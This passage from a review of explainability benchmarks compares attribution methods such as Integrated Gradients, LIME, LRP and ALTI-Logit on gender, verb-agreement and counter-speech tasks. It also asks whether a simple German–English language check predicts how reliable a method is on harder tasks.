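| Parts trained | All gendered words | Subject only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| Last layer | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| Last layer and token vectors, both from scratch | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Last layer from scratch, token vectors fine-tuned | 99.8 | 97.4 |
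| Whole model | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| One-layer network, from scratch | 99.5 | 85.1 |

Each explanation method was graded by the share of its score mass that fell on the changed words. Integrated Gradients did best on every version of BERT, followed by LIME and Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. On the subject-only sentences, most methods put less than a quarter of their score mass on the changed words. Nearly all methods did better on the one-layer network, where gradient times input came first.

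None of the methods beat a baseline that scores each word by how strongly the word's frequency varies with the label across the dataset. Because this baseline doesn't use the model, it would fail the parameter-randomisation test, just like the program that highlights word pieces.

The baseline wins because Wilming and colleagues count a score as correct if the word is statistically associated with the label, whether or not the model used it. They deliberately measure this instead of faithfulness. Suppose BERT has learned from its pre-training texts to associate *kitchen* with women. If it uses that word to classify a sentence, a faithful method should highlight it, but this counts as an error in the benchmark.

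The methods scored higher when Wilming and colleagues also trained the token vectors, although accuracy rose only from 98.7 to 99.8 per cent on the sentences with all gendered words changed. They attribute the higher scores to a reduction in gender bias. This is plausible, but the measure treats *kitchen* and *heart* alike, so it can't show whether the misplaced scores fell on stereotyped words. The researchers also acknowledge that their answer key treats each word separately and leaves out evidence that depends on a combination of words.

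### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the evidence depends on grammar. Two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the right evidence was the verb's subject. The researchers took about 29,000 examples from natural text and found the subjects with an automatic parser. As in a well-designed German–English check, they explained the difference between the two possible answers' scores, and only for correct predictions.

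The researchers tested two gradient methods and three methods that divide the model's output among its parts: LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. LRP treats the attention weights as constants, whereas AttnLRP also traces how the model computed them. ALTI-Logit traces the contributions of the attention layers back to individual tokens, but not those of the feed-forward layers. The researchers did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

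The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject. The smaller model comes first in each pair.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 / 88.5 | 69.0 / 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 / 56.0 | 73.8 / 82.3 | 69.0 / 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 / 64.1 | 70.5 / 77.9 | 88.4 / 88.5 |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 77.5 / 55.5 | 59.2 / 57.9 | 28.3 / 27.5 |
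| Gradient times input | 29.2 / 21.2 | 26.2 / 32.1 | 36.5 / 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The best method depends on the model. AttnLRP leads on Llama but comes third on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit is best. The length of the gradient vector ties for first on the smaller BERT but is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues cannot explain these differences, since the models have similar components.

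The chance level is much lower for BERT. Arras and colleagues suggest that this is because its tokenizer produces longer inputs, but that is unlikely to account for a threefold difference. BERT can also read the words after the verb, which would lengthen the input much more.

One measure was unsuitable. It counts a token's score as right if the score is positive for a token in the subject, or zero or negative for any other token. Random scores were right for 50 per cent of tokens, and most methods did worse. The length of the gradient vector was right for only 4 per cent on BERT, because a length is never negative and only about 4 per cent of the tokens belong to the subject. The measure assumes that only the subject supports the correct verb form, which is wrong for grammar because another word in the sentence may also support it. A similar assumption is more reasonable for a mixed-language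 document, because English words are evidence against German.

A faulty answer key can also distort the scores. According to Arras and colleagues, an earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues always treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. The score they used to compare results is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. On the smaller GPT-2, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with the faulty key and 0.81 with the corrected one. Language labels avoid this problem because they come from the files and don't need a parser.

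### Do the rankings agree?

The gender and grammar benchmarks share only two methods, the length of the gradient vector and gradient times input, so the results of one can't confirm which method is best on the other. Arras and colleagues left out Integrated Gradients because its results depend on choices such as the baseline, and a user without an answer key has no way to make those choices well.

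Earlier experiments also compared the two shared methods. On BERT, the length of the gradient did better than gradient times input, both in the verb task and in the tests with planted tokens by Bastings and colleagues. On the recurrent networks of Poerner and colleagues, gradient times input did better on a similar verb agreement task. This suggests that the type of network matters more than the task, at least for these two methods. If so, a German–English result for BERT would be a better guide to other tasks with BERT than to any task with Llama.

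The gender benchmark fits this pattern less well. On BERT, it ranks Integrated Gradients and LIME above gradient length, which matched or beat both in most of the tests with planted tokens. The benchmark's measure may be responsible, because gradient length gives every token a positive score and so loses score mass to irrelevant words even when the right word scores highest.

### Counter speech, where nobody knows the answer

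In their deletion test on counter speech, Böck and colleagues also correlated the scores of each text's four highest-scored tokens with the change in the probability of the predicted class. A negative correlation is good because it means that removing higher-scored tokens lowered the probability more.

On 55 Twitter replies, the median correlation was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for Integrated Gradients. On 535 YouTube comments, the correlations for GlobEnc and Integrated Gradients were spread from −1 to 1.

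If each correlation is computed from only four tokens, unrelated numbers would produce roughly this spread, and the median of 55 such correlations would usually lie between −0.26 and 0.26. By this rough standard, the Integrated Gradients result on the Twitter replies could be chance, while the LIME and GlobEnc results probably aren't. LIME's lead over GlobEnc is less certain.

LIME also has an advantage in this test because, like the test, it works by deleting tokens. Other tests favour other methods. Böck and colleagues cite a study of sentiment analysis with BERT, by Bodria and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients came first and LIME second. That study checked whether the sum of a text's scores had the sign that matched the prediction. The completeness of Integrated Gradients nearly guarantees this if the baseline is neutral.

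The researchers also asked people to rate the three methods, applied to YouTube comments, from 1 to 5 for understandability, sufficiency, trustworthiness, satisfaction and helpfulness. LIME had the highest average on every criterion, from 2.7 to 3.4. Integrated Gradients averaged between 2.5 and 3.0, and GlobEnc between 2.0 and 2.8. LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients was statistically significant for every criterion except satisfaction. Each method's explanations appeared in their original visual design, so the ratings may partly reflect the display.

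In another task, participants guessed the model's answer for five comments, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations raised their accuracy by at least 12.9 percentage points. Integrated Gradients helped slightly more than the other two methods, by 2.9 points, although participants felt least confident with it. They saw the same five comments both times, so some of the improvement may come from rereading them. The model was also right about all five, so anyone who recognised counter speech would have guessed its answer without understanding how the model worked.

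Böck and colleagues did not run any of these three methods on German and English text, so we can't tell from their study whether results on the easy task predict results on the hard one. Finding out would require testing the same methods on both tasks, preferably with the same version of BERT. Three methods would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of three methods agree completely one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five methods.

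### What an easy task can predict

The main argument for simple checks is that they take little work, because the labels come with the corpus, and their failures are easy to recognise. If a method gives *der* a negative score for German, something is wrong with the method, the code or the classifier. Errors in the code, such as a reversed sign or scores assigned to the wrong tokens, would affect every other task too.

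The main argument against trusting such a method elsewhere is that a single word is enough to identify a language. A method that runs the classifier on each word alone and uses the resulting log-odds as that word's score would probably do very well on mixed-language documents. It would also pass the randomisation test, because its scores depend on the model. But in a film review containing *not bad*, it would probably count both words as negative, although together they are mild praise. LIMSSE, an existing method, did well on the mixed documents of Poerner and colleagues but badly on verb agreement.

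A pass is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable elsewhere. Suppose that half of the available methods are reliable on some harder task, and that 95 per cent of the reliable methods and 60 per cent of the unreliable ones pass the German–English check. A pass then raises the probability that a method is reliable on the harder task from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. These pass rates are invented, and estimating them would require testing many methods on both tasks.

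A method that deletes single words may fail on German and English because of saturation but still work on counter speech, where the classifier is less certain. Before rejecting a method, the evaluator should repeat the check with log-odds and with documents that contain almost equal amounts of German and English. If the method then passes, the classifier's certainty probably caused the original failure, and the method may still be useful on harder tasks.
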